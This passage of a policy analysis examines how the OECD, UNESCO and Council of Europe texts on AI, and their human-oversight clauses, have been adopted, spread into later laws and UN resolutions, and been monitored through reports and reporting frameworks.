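UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation by consensus, which means that no state objected strongly enough to demand a vote. A government that had doubts but kept quiet therefore counts the same as one that campaigned for the text. Japan, for example, is one of the 193 adopting states despite its reservation about the clause on legal personality.

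The 193 UNESCO members are also easy to mistake for the 193 members of the United Nations. UNESCO's members included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members, but not the United States, Israel or Liechtenstein. The United States, whose companies lead the development of AI, was therefore not among the states that adopted the text.

The United States left UNESCO during President Trump's first term, returned in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Africanews' *US leaves UNESCO again* (2025) counts this as the third American departure. The State Department said that UNESCO advances "divisive social and cultural causes" and that involvement in it is not in the national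 interest (Michigan Public, 2025). These objections are to UNESCO as a whole and do not clearly show what the administration thinks of human oversight.

The UNESCO Recommendation has applied to the United States at most by default, and from January it will not apply at all. UNESCO addresses the Recommendation to its member states, which have included the United States for the past three and a half years. But the United States had no vote when UNESCO adopted the text in 2021, and it did not have to approve texts adopted in its absence when it rejoined. Members had a year to submit the Recommendation to their national authorities, and that year ended before the United States returned.

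China was a UNESCO member in 2021 and did not block the consensus on the Recommendation, so it nominally supports a text that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Experts cited by Axios expect the American departure from UNESCO to increase China's influence in the UN system. The departure leaves UNESCO without the United States, which remains in the OECD. China belongs to UNESCO but not to the OECD.

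### Twenty-one signatures and two ratifications

The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention on 23 October 2026:

- *Fifteen Council of Europe members:* Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- *Five other states:* Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.
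- *The European Union.*

Ten of the signatories to the Council of Europe Convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Türkiye, which had complained that the first draft was too vague, has not signed either.

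No EU country has signed the Council of Europe convention separately. Under EU law, agreements the EU concludes also bind its member states, so France and Germany will take on duties under the convention through the EU. But the EU limited its commitment to matters within its own powers, so the convention may not fully cover its member states.

The EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina was second, on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). As of 26 November, the Council's list for that month included no signatures or ratifications of the convention.

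The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, while Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards both. The convention therefore still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. It will enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the last required ratification. If that ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Some websites wrongly say that it did so in November 2025, before anyone had ratified it.

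The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under the Biden administration and was still on the list of signatories in October. A president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Until the United States ratifies this one, its only duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

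China could not have signed the Council of Europe convention because it took no part in the negotiations, which the Council opened to non-European states "sharing the values and aims" of the organization. Its absence from the convention is therefore weaker evidence of its views than its absence from the OECD list, which it could have joined at any time.

### What ratification covers

Governments that ratify the convention do not all accept the same duties, because each declares whether it will apply the convention's rules to private companies in general or take "other appropriate measures". By October 2026 three signatories had made a declaration:

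| Signatory | Choice for private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations |
| European Union | Apply them through the EU AI Act; other EU law may also contribute |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures |

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses loans to people from a particular ethnic group. If Norway ratifies on its present terms, it will have to ensure that these applicants can complain effectively and, if the impact on their rights is significant, that they have the safeguards in Article 15. Ukraine would also have to address the discrimination but could choose a different method. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures, so a code of conduct for banks might be enough. The drafters expect governments that take this route to develop their approach over time, and any government can amend its declaration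 at any time.

How demanding the EU's choice is depends on the timetable of the AI Act. Two months after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as lending, until December 2027. If the convention enters into force before then, the EU will have to rely on its other laws, such as data protection law, in the meantime.

The option of "other appropriate measures" would matter more for the United States than for any other signatory. The country could ratify the convention and still rely largely on voluntary commitments from its AI companies. Ratifying on those terms would bring federal agencies under the convention, which would help people who deal with them, but it would do much less to change how the companies build their systems.

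The convention's exemption for national security applies regardless of who carries out the activity. A private contractor that uses software to search phone records for an intelligence agency could therefore be exempt. The convention would cover the same software if the police used it to investigate burglaries, because it covers ordinary law enforcement unless national security is at stake. The distinction probably won't be this clear in every case, and the government that benefits from the exemption will usually be the first to decide whether it applies.

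The Convention excludes national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps defence outside the organization's work. It also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development must in principle comply with the Convention as well.

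Other international law, including human rights treaties, still applies to security and defence. But a government that ratifies the convention makes no new commitment about who makes the decision when an AI system selects a missile target. This is a serious gap in a norm about consequential decisions. UNESCO's clause on life-and-death decisions has no exception for armies, but the text is only a recommendation.

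### Has any text reached a third of the world's states?

Finnemore and Sikkink's tentative threshold for a norm cascade is a third of the world's states, or about 65 of 193. Only UNESCO's Recommendation passes it:

| Form of commitment | Number of states | Share of the world's states |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the OECD Principles | 47 | 24% |
| Adherence, or G20 membership in 2019 | 52 | 27% |
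| UNESCO membership in November 2021 | 193 | Nearly all |
| Signature of the convention | 20, or 47 with the EU's 27 members | 10%, or 24% |
| Ratification of the convention | 1, or 28 with the EU's 27 members | 1%, or 15% |

The OECD Principles and the convention's signatures each happen to cover 47 states, 18 short of a third of the world's total. Adding the G20 countries to the OECD's adherents reduces the shortfall to 13. The convention's count depends heavily on whether the EU is treated as one party or as its individual member states. Counting the member states gives 28 ratifications, which is probably the fairer figure because the treaty will bind their governments once it is in force, although most of them made no separate decision to join.

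The UNESCO Recommendation's adoption by consensus shows much less commitment than it appears to. A government can let a consensus pass without changing anything, whereas each state that adopted women's suffrage had to change its own law. Since nearly every government has already joined the consensus, any further pressure has to focus on what governments do.

Silent agreement still has some value. A government that lets an AI system make life-and-death decisions can't easily say it never accepted a norm against this, because critics can quote the text it allowed to pass. It may have to justify itself, as the United States did over land mines in South Korea. But this is a reason to watch how governments respond to criticism, which the count of 193 doesn't measure.

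The count for the convention could also mislead. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, and if they ratified next, the first binding AI treaty would take effect with five parties. None of the non-European states that helped negotiate it would be parties, and most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems would be based in countries that had not ratified it.

The positions of the two leading AI powers are a better guide than the totals:

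| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | Adherent since 2019 | Not an adherent |
| G20 AI Principles | Welcomed them in 2019 | Welcomed them in 2019 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not a member at adoption; leaves UNESCO on 31 December 2026 | Member at adoption |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Cannot join before entry into force, and then only by invitation |

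The G20 row is the only one in which both countries clearly took part, and it has the weakest commitment and the oldest text. If either country is critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, none of the three organizations has yet got past the hardest part of spreading the norm.

However, the EU's declaration covers private actors that sell or use AI systems in the European Union, wherever they are based. An American or Chinese company that sells a system to a European bank will have to follow the AI Act even if its own government never ratifies the convention. Access to a large market can therefore partly make up for a government's absence, though only for the systems that companies choose to sell there. Norms about land mines or voting, by contrast, usually changed nothing in countries whose governments did not join.

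## Has the wording on human oversight passed into laws and other agreements?

Very little of the wording on human oversight has passed into later laws and agreements, as far as anyone can trace. Lawmakers and treaty negotiators have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, but not its clause on human oversight or UNESCO's stronger ones. Later texts mention human oversight, sometimes prominently, but their wording usually looks more like that of earlier American, European or Singaporean documents than that of the three texts.

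### How the OECD's definition spread

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US Congress used nearly the same words in its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions, reports that Presidents Biden and Trump then put the Act's definition into six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. By November 2025 several US states had passed laws with similar wording.

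The revised definition of November 2023 spread faster. Colorado used a close variant in its AI Act of May 2024. The Council of Europe put the new definition into its convention the same month and explained why in the Explanatory Report: besides the quality of the OECD's work, shared terms would help governments to co-operate and to apply different instruments coherently. The drafters also took most of the OECD's list of stages in a system's lifecycle, down to the sentence about retiring a system at any point during its operation. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the definition in the EU AI Act comes from the OECD too. (Adams and colleagues list the Act under the 2019 definition, but the adopted version follows the revision.)

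The law firm White & Case notes that the EU's definition of AI is not identical to the OECD's and that definitions still vary between jurisdictions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that South Korea wrote its own, based on the simulation of human cognition. This is a little surprising, since a South Korean vice-minister chaired the OECD's expert group.

Laws that copy the OECD's wording can also keep old versions of it. US federal law still refers to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. Nathan Walker, a contributor to the handbook, wants Congress to adopt the new wording. Margaret Mitchell, another contributor, prefers the old wording because the new one leaves out the people who develop AI systems, and so makes AI seem to exist apart from human creation. If Mitchell is right, the most widely copied part of the OECD text is now less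 likely to remind lawmakers that people are in charge.

A definition is easier for legislators to borrow than an oversight clause, because nearly every AI law needs one and it doesn't impose duties on anyone by itself, as an oversight clause does. The OECD's oversight clause is also awkward to copy into a statute, because a duty to have safeguards "such as" a capacity for oversight would leave a court with little to enforce. A legislator who wanted an enforceable duty would have to write a new one.

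Borrowed ideas are also harder to detect than borrowed definitions, because drafters tend to keep a definition's words. A legislator who took the idea of human oversight from the OECD and rewrote it would leave no trace in the text. Comparing the wording therefore probably exaggerates how much more influence the definition has had than the idea of human oversight.

### Building on the OECD without its oversight clause

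In October 2023 the G7, whose seven member countries all adhere to the OECD Principles, agreed a voluntary code for developers of the most capable AI systems. The code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is meant to "build on the existing OECD AI Principles". Its eleven actions cover topics such as testing, security, incident reports and watermarks, but none mentions human oversight, human agency or human determination.

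The drafters clearly used the OECD text. They want developers to enable traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions", which is the OECD's own phrase. They copied this provision but left out the neighbouring one on oversight, possibly because the code is written for developers, who rarely decide on anyone's benefits or diagnosis. That doesn't fully explain the omission, because the OECD addressed its oversight clause to everyone who builds or runs AI systems, and developers largely determine whether a user can interrupt or correct a system.

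The Council of Europe's negotiators took both the OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation into account, according to the Explanatory Report, and representatives of both organizations took part in the talks. Yet the convention contains neither organization's wording on oversight. The only visible trace is in the Explanatory Report, where the drafters added a footnote to the words "human oversight" and connected the idea, without explanation, with "human determination and human agency". "Determination" appears in UNESCO's text and the OECD's 2019 text, and the OECD had added "agency" two weeks before the convention was adopted.

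A citation is weak evidence that a norm has spread. The G7 and the Council of Europe both acknowledged the OECD Principles and took specific wording from them, but not the wording on oversight.

### What the UN General Assembly agreed

The widest agreement on human oversight since UNESCO's is in the resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States introduced it, and the draft listed 55 sponsors, including Japan. In the preamble, governments took note of UNESCO's Recommendation but did not name the OECD Principles. Paragraph 6(k) encourages governments to promote human oversight, for example through "review of automated decisions" or, where appropriate, "human decision-making alternatives" or effective redress.

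Although the resolution cites UNESCO, this wording seems more likely to come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022. The United States introduced the resolution, and two of the Blueprint's five principles were "Notice and Explanation" and "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback". Paragraph 6(k) of the resolution also calls for "notice and explanation", alongside human oversight. Nothing in the resolution resembles UNESCO's distinctive idea that people should take the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse.

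The negotiators of the Council of Europe convention finished their work in the same month. They had removed the right to human review after objections from Japan and, reportedly, the United States, yet both countries were now sponsoring a text that recommends human review as an example of good practice. They seem to have objected less to human review than to a legal duty to provide it.

China did not ask for a vote, so both leading AI powers have accepted a sentence that promotes human oversight. None of the three texts clearly has the acceptance of both. But getting their agreement required very weak wording. Governments should act "where appropriate, in line with their national priorities", and the word "or" allows them to offer compensation afterwards instead of having a person review the decision. A welfare agency could stop payments automatically, pay arrears to those who complained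 successfully, and still comply with paragraph 6(k). The resolution also covers only civilian AI.

In August 2025, a second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It lists "robust human oversight" among the Dialogue's subjects, a phrase that was already in a UN draft from June 2025 and remained unchanged through the negotiations. The resolution only makes oversight a topic for discussion. It recalls only earlier UN resolutions and mentions none of the three texts.

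### Speeches in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. UNESCO helped run the Dialogue's secretariat, so it could put its ideas forward directly.

Some speakers there went further than all three texts. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening session that in every high-stakes decision in justice, health care and policing "machines can inform, but humans must decide and answer", according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Setting the Scene*. His statement is very close to UNESCO's clause on diagnosis and treatment in health care, but it is stricter on courts and policing, where the UNESCO Recommendation does not expressly require a person to decide. Guterres did not attribute the idea to the Recommendation.

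The UN's *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights* records a more exact statement by Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In the session on human rights, he warned that oversight "cannot be just a rubber stamp" and said it needs an identified person with authority, competence, time, independence and the power to alter or even stop a system. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report already lists competence and authority, and Türk adds time and independence. A caseworker with ninety seconds per file, for example, would not have enough time. A government that wrote Türk's list into law would have a better oversight rule than it could assemble from any one of the three texts.

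No government has to follow these speeches, however. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines the two co-chairs' subsequent summary, in which they saw four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development if governments weigh its risks, the divides between countries, human rights with a particular emphasis on children, and international co-operation. Human oversight is not one of these areas, although it was in the title of one of the Dialogue's four themes. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight.

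The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test. Its co-chairs have to hold consultations in which governments try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. If those include human oversight, governments will have had to accept the wording rather than just hear it in a speech.

### Two laws and a regional guide

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to the OECD policy database entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires businesses that provide "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The OECD Principles contain no such binding duty for a defined class of systems. The law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), groups the Act with the EU AI Act as a comprehensive regime, and the Korean Act's general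 design looks closer to the EU Act than to the OECD Principles. But the oversight duty is short and general enough that legislators could have written it without drawing on another text.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 uses the OECD's definition of AI, but its wording on human review seems to come from the EU. Rumman Chowdhury, who wrote the handbook's entry on Colorado, thinks the definition arrived through the EU's draft law and a US standards framework. The Act exempts from its high-risk rules some systems that detect patterns in past decisions, provided that they do not replace a person's assessment without enough human review. The EU AI Act has almost the same exemption, and Colorado's legislators are unlikely to have written such a specific one independently. As of March 2026, Colorado had postponed the law's application.

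In Southeast Asia, the ten governments of ASEAN published a voluntary guide on AI governance in February 2024. It offers three levels of human involvement, depending on how likely and how severe the harm might be: a person takes the decision ("human-in-the-loop"), a person monitors the system and can step in ("human-over-the-loop"), or the system decides alone ("human-out-of-the-loop"). Singapore had published this scheme in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its Principles. The scheme is more practical than the OECD's clause because an organization can use it to choose a level, but the third level allows some decisions to be made without human oversight.

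The clearest matches in wording are these:

| Later text | Its wording | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | OECD definition, 2019: the same words |
| G7 code, 2023 | Traceability of "datasets, processes, and decisions" | OECD Principles, 2019: nearly the same words |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | "human decision-making alternatives" | White House Blueprint, 2022: "Human Alternatives" |
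| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | "without sufficient human review" | EU AI Act: "without proper human review" |
| ASEAN guide, 2024 | Human in, over or out of the loop | Singapore's framework, 2019: the same three levels |

The two matches with the OECD text have nothing to do with oversight. The three matches on oversight lead somewhere else.

### An idea with many possible sources

Human oversight was already a common idea when the OECD took it up. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) identified eleven principles in 84 documents on AI ethics from around the world. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73. Human oversight was not a category of its own, and the nearest one, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34. Fjeld and colleagues (2020) did give "human control of technology" its own heading, and found it in 69 percent of the 36 prominent documents they compared.

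The figures of 34 out of 84 and 69 percent differ partly because the two teams sorted their material differently and partly because they studied different documents. Neither figure measures the OECD's influence, because many of the documents were older than its Principles. If anything, the figures suggest that the OECD wrote down something that many companies, governments and campaigners were already saying.

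The OECD seems to have borrowed its present phrase, "human agency and oversight", from European guidelines. An expert group advising the European Commission published them in April 2019, with that phrase as the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The OECD adopted its Principles a month later with "human determination" instead, and switched to the European phrase in 2024.

Other precedents are even older. EU data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions since 2018. In August of that year, nine months before the OECD Principles, the US Congress included the phrase "without significant human oversight" in a defence law. The phrase was part of a definition of AI systems, which were identified partly by their ability to do a task without much oversight. It did not require or recommend oversight, which is a good reason to be careful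 with searches that only count a phrase.

A government that writes "human oversight" into a law in 2026 could therefore have taken the phrase from the OECD, UNESCO, the EU AI Act, its own data protection lawyers or general usage, or from several of these at once. Agreement between a national law and an international text doesn't show where the national wording came from. Giardini and Fritz sorted regulatory requirements from around the world under the OECD's headings and showed that the two overlap, but a rule can fit under a heading even if its drafters never read it.

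The OECD is less cautious, calling the Principles "instrumental in shaping AI governance globally" in its post on the 2024 revision. The post's most concrete evidence is the use of OECD definitions in the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States. The claim is fair about definitions, but the post gives no evidence about human oversight, which it doesn't mention.

### What would count as evidence of influence?

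Drafting records would be the best evidence of whether a law took its oversight wording from one of these texts. In the Explanatory Report to the convention, for example, the drafters named the OECD text, gave its date and explained why they chose it. A similar note from a justice ministry about an oversight clause would show where that country's wording came from.

Failing that, the wording has to be distinctive. "Human oversight" is too common to show where a law's wording came from. UNESCO's Recommendation is easier to recognize because few other texts reserve decisions for people on the ground that the effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". A national law with that condition would be a strong sign of UNESCO's influence. Neither the UN resolutions nor the Colorado Act includes the condition.

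The OECD's revisions also provide a kind of natural experiment, because governments that copy from the OECD should change their wording after it does. This happened with the definition. Congress used the 2019 version in 2020, while Colorado and the Council of Europe used the 2023 version in 2024. For oversight, the equivalent evidence would be laws that refer to "human determination" before May 2024 and to "human agency and oversight" afterwards. Even that pattern would be hard to interpret, because the EU's guidelines had the second phrase all along. "Determination" is a better sign of copying from the OECD, and in the later texts compared here it appears only in the Council of Europe's footnote.

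The timing of changes within countries could also help show UNESCO's influence. If a dozen governments added human review to their draft laws soon after working with UNESCO on their AI policies, and similar governments without such help did not, this would suggest influence even if none of them used UNESCO's words. The data for such comparisons is improving. During the week of the Geneva Dialogue, for example, Lawyers Hub, an African organization that works on law and technology, launched an index of AI strategies, laws and institutions in every African state. Researchers would still have to establish what each government had planned before it began working with UNESCO.

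All of this may underrate the three texts' influence, because people presumably stop citing a norm's source once they have internalized the norm, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. An official who helped negotiate the UNESCO Recommendation might later put human review into a procurement rule without thinking of the Recommendation. But governments don't seem to take human oversight of AI for granted, since negotiators were still removing references to human review from a treaty in 2024.

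## Who checks whether governments do what the texts say?

Nobody currently checks regularly whether governments ensure that people can overrule AI systems. The OECD has the longest record of following up its text, but it relies mostly on what governments tell it and collects very little information about human oversight. UNESCO looks more closely at individual countries, mainly to advise them. The Council of Europe convention provides for more formal procedures than either, but they can't start until the treaty enters into force.

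Human oversight is also hard to check from a distance, unlike whether a country lets women vote. To find out whether caseworkers at a welfare agency can overrule its AI system in practice, somebody has to learn how long they have for each file, how often they disagree with the system and how their managers react when they do. The ministry that answers an international questionnaire may know none of this.

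### The OECD's reports to its Council

In 2019 the OECD Council told its Digital Policy Committee, on which governments sit, to report within five years on how adherents were implementing the AI Principles. The report arrived in April 2024. Under the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the next report is due by May 2029 and later ones "at least every ten years", so the following one could come as late as 2039. Ten years is a long time in this field, since ChatGPT appeared and spread around the world within the first five-year period. The committee can report more often, and it approved interim reports in 2021 and 2023.

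For the 2024 report, the OECD drew on a survey that it sends twice a year to government contact points, who were then in 70 jurisdictions. In December 2023, it added a questionnaire about difficulties with the Principles and whether they were still relevant. The OECD found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017, and that adherents had reported 850 AI policy initiatives. It concluded that the evidence for each of the five values-based principles "indicates progress by Adherents".

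The OECD's discussion of these five principles doesn't make clear what a government has to do to count as making progress. It lists examples of what adherents have done, most of them supplied by governments themselves, but sets no benchmark and names no government that has fallen behind.

Principle 1.2 contains the clause on human oversight. The examples for this principle include a compulsory human rights assessment for algorithms in the Dutch public sector, privacy guidance in South Korea and Mexico, a Turkish "trust stamp" and American work against discriminatory algorithms. None of them gives a person the power to review an AI system's output or stop the system.

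The OECD report cites two binding rules on human oversight but discusses both under other headings. Under transparency, it cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as establishing a "right to explanation", although the article restricts fully automated decisions and entitles people to human intervention in them. It also cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, mainly for its impact assessments, and does not mention that the directive reserves the final decision for a person where the impact is high. A reader who relied on the report would seriously underestimate what adherents had done on human oversight.

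The questionnaire is weaker evidence than the survey. According to the OECD, "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI. The chart behind this statement combines only seven replies, although 46 states and the EU had adhered to the Principles at the time. Seventeen replied to the matching question about opportunities.

Some governments wanted the OECD to do more, and suggested procedures for monitoring progress, with benchmarks and case studies. One thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the Principles were, especially for the most advanced systems. By April 2024 the OECD was also preparing reviews of AI policy in Germany and Egypt. A review of a single country can go much deeper than a list of examples from all countries.

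The clearest result of the 2024 report was the revision of the Principles. The report had no consequences for any particular government. The OECD marked it "For Official Use", although Austria's Federal Chancellery has a copy on its website.

The OECD checks compliance much more strictly under its Anti-Bribery Convention. Officials from other member countries visit each country in turn, question prosecutors and companies, and publish a report that the country under review cannot veto. That convention is a binding treaty, so governments had accepted a legal duty before the reviews began. Still, the OECD has the experience to run such reviews for AI if its members wanted them.

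### A database of policies

Between reports, the OECD tracks governments' AI policies in an online database, which it has relaunched as the Policy Navigator. It now has more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organizations, according to the OECD, up from 1,020 in January 2024. Government contact points and OECD analysts add to it.

An entry in the database shows that a policy exists but gives much less information about whether it works. For example, the database's entry about itself (OECD, 2025) lists the category, type, status and starting year, and that the initiative is non-binding, but none of these fields covers human oversight or results. The overview reads "To be determined", though an analyst had updated the entry that December.

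The number of initiatives shows very little about compliance, because a law that requires a person to review every benefit decision and a leaflet about AI ethics each count as one initiative. In its 2024 report, the OECD also counted initiatives by principle, but these counts don't isolate human oversight, because principle 1.2, which includes it, also covers privacy, fairness, disinformation and labour rights.

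The database is more useful to outsiders who already know what they are looking for, though they have to do the checking themselves. A journalist, for instance, could find South Korea's AI Basic Act there, read the duty to supervise high-impact systems and ask the government how it enforces that duty.

The OECD has also built an index that "assesses countries' progress in implementing the OECD Recommendation on AI" (linked from OECD posts such as *Inside AI risk management*). The index could put more pressure on governments than the reports do, because countries dislike ranking low. But in 2024 the OECD planned to base it on data it already had, including the policy database. An index built that way would have the same gap on human oversight as its sources.

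### What companies tell the OECD

Even a complete record of government policy would leave out much of what companies do, or fail to do, about human oversight. The OECD learns about companies separately, through the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which it launched in February 2025 at the G7's request. Companies and other organizations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. The framework monitors the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, not the OECD Principles.

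The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had questions on testing, security, training data, watermarks and many other topics, but none on human oversight. This is unsurprising, because the G7 code doesn't mention it either.

By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports, nine from Japan and seven from the United States. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all of them, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies seldom distinguished between safeguards they had and safeguards they planned, and rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked. Some developers of large AI models answered mainly by citing their own published documents.

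Organizations had to confirm that their answers were accurate, but nobody else had to check them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report show which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review and what the auditor found. Without these details, a well-written report from a careless company can look much like one from a careful company.

In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, participants also "strongly object" to any ranking because it could penalize honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness in a voluntary report would rank below one that keeps quiet. But as Bogen and colleagues note, a company with unusually good practices also gains less from reporting if outsiders can't see that its practices are better. None of the ten findings in the OECD's summary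 is about human oversight.

The OECD (2026) launched the second version, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, on 28 May, and it does include questions about human oversight. Organizations that develop or deploy AI agents have to indicate which controls they use. They can tick a box for "human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms", such as approval for sensitive actions, ways to escalate a problem to a person, or a means of interrupting the agent. Another box is for controls "not currently implemented". A separate question about what happens after deployment covers the ability to interrupt a series of autonomous actions, override an agent's permission to use tools, or take back authority delegated to it.

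These questions are an improvement, and they come close to the clause on overriding AI systems that the OECD added to its Principles in 2024. But the single box combines forms of oversight that should be separate. A company whose staff approve every payment an agent makes would tick it, and so would a company that has a stop button but lets the agent pay anyone without approval. The box also appears only in the question about agents. The questionnaire has no equivalent for an ordinary system that recommends whose benefits to stop, where a caseworker's power to disagree matters most.

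By the launch, more than 50 organizations had promised to report under the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, a preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The OECD's next full analysis will include those that reported by 1 September 2026. The OECD has begun to publish early findings in a series of posts. The second, *Governing agentic AI*, covers how organizations govern AI agents.

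The framework has a large geographical gap. The first round was open only to organizations based in OECD countries, in members of the Global Partnership on AI or in other adherents to the Principles. Chinese companies could not take part because China belongs to none of these groups. Indian companies could, and one of them, Infosys, has promised a report under the new version.

### UNESCO's diagnosis of countries

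UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about each recommendation. UNESCO usually collects these reports every four years, which put the first round on the AI Recommendation in 2025. Each government describes its own policies, so one that wants to look good can leave out whatever it has not done. The Executive Board, made up of 58 member states, considers a summary before it goes to the General Conference. Other governments therefore look at the result, but no independent body assesses it.

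UNESCO's more distinctive tool is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long assessment of how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically. It covers five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. It includes a national consultation with AI experts and other interested groups, and leads to policy recommendations for the government. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that the assessment was under way in more than 70 countries, which is not a count of completed assessments.

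Using this method in Chile, UNESCO found that ministries lacked clear arrangements for co-ordinating data quality and governance, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. It traced several other problems to this: Chile had no policies on AI and the environment, large gaps in knowledge about how the public sector governed technology, and little information about AI's ethical effects on children, women and sexual minorities.

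UNESCO is more candid here than the OECD was in its 2024 report, because it names countries and describes what is missing in each. In Senegal, AI farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in the countryside. In Kenya, 17 percent of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44 percent in towns.

None of these findings is about human oversight, though the Chilean one about the public sector comes closest. If a government doesn't know how its agencies govern the technology they use, it is unlikely to know whether their staff can overrule an AI system. UNESCO selected the findings for a commission interested in science and innovation, so the full country reports may well contain more. But the method assesses a whole country at once. It could show that a law on automated decisions exists, but it isn't designed to show whether a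 caseworker in one office has ninety seconds to review each file.

UNESCO also has the Ethical Impact Assessment, a set of questions about a single AI system, which is the right level for checking oversight. It is mainly for public bodies that are thinking of buying a system, and it includes a section on human oversight and determination. A welfare agency that completed it honestly would have to consider who could overrule the system before anyone lost a benefit. But the agency would be assessing itself, and it may never share its answers with anyone outside. According to UNESCO, a project with European Commission funding is piloting both this assessment and the readiness assessment in 18 countries.

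That project is typical of how UNESCO pays for this work. The Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded readiness assessments in 15 countries over three projects, and Japan has funded them in 24, with a focus on Africa and small island states. Donors therefore strongly influence which countries get an assessment. This may be the right priority for helping governments that have few experts of their own, but it is a poor way to check compliance, because the countries that build the most capable AI systems are the least likely to need a donor's help and so the least likely to be assessed.

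UNESCO will lose about 8 percent of its budget when the United States leaves at the end of 2026. The assessments may lose less funding than other programmes, since their main named donors are a private foundation, Japan and the European Commission. The effect on reporting is more certain, because UNESCO will no longer be entitled to a report from the United States, whose companies lead the AI field.

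### What the convention provides for

The convention's main follow-up body will be a Conference of the Parties, with a seat for every government that has joined. According to the Council of Europe, the Conference can identify problems with the convention, propose amendments, recommend how to interpret particular terms and, if the governments concerned agree, help settle disputes. Its recommendations will not be binding, but governments should take them into account in good faith.

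The convention's Conference of the Parties has no fixed timetable. The convention provides for it to meet "periodically", but a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers has to request each meeting. The drafters present this as flexibility. It also means that the Conference might not meet for years if most governments would rather not discuss their records and the Committee of Ministers doesn't request a meeting.

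Each government must report to the Conference within two years of joining the convention, and periodically after that. The report must describe how the government applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with the risks from private companies. The convention lists no other topics and does not provide for the reports to be public. A government could therefore meet the reporting requirement without mentioning whether anyone reviews an AI system's decisions.

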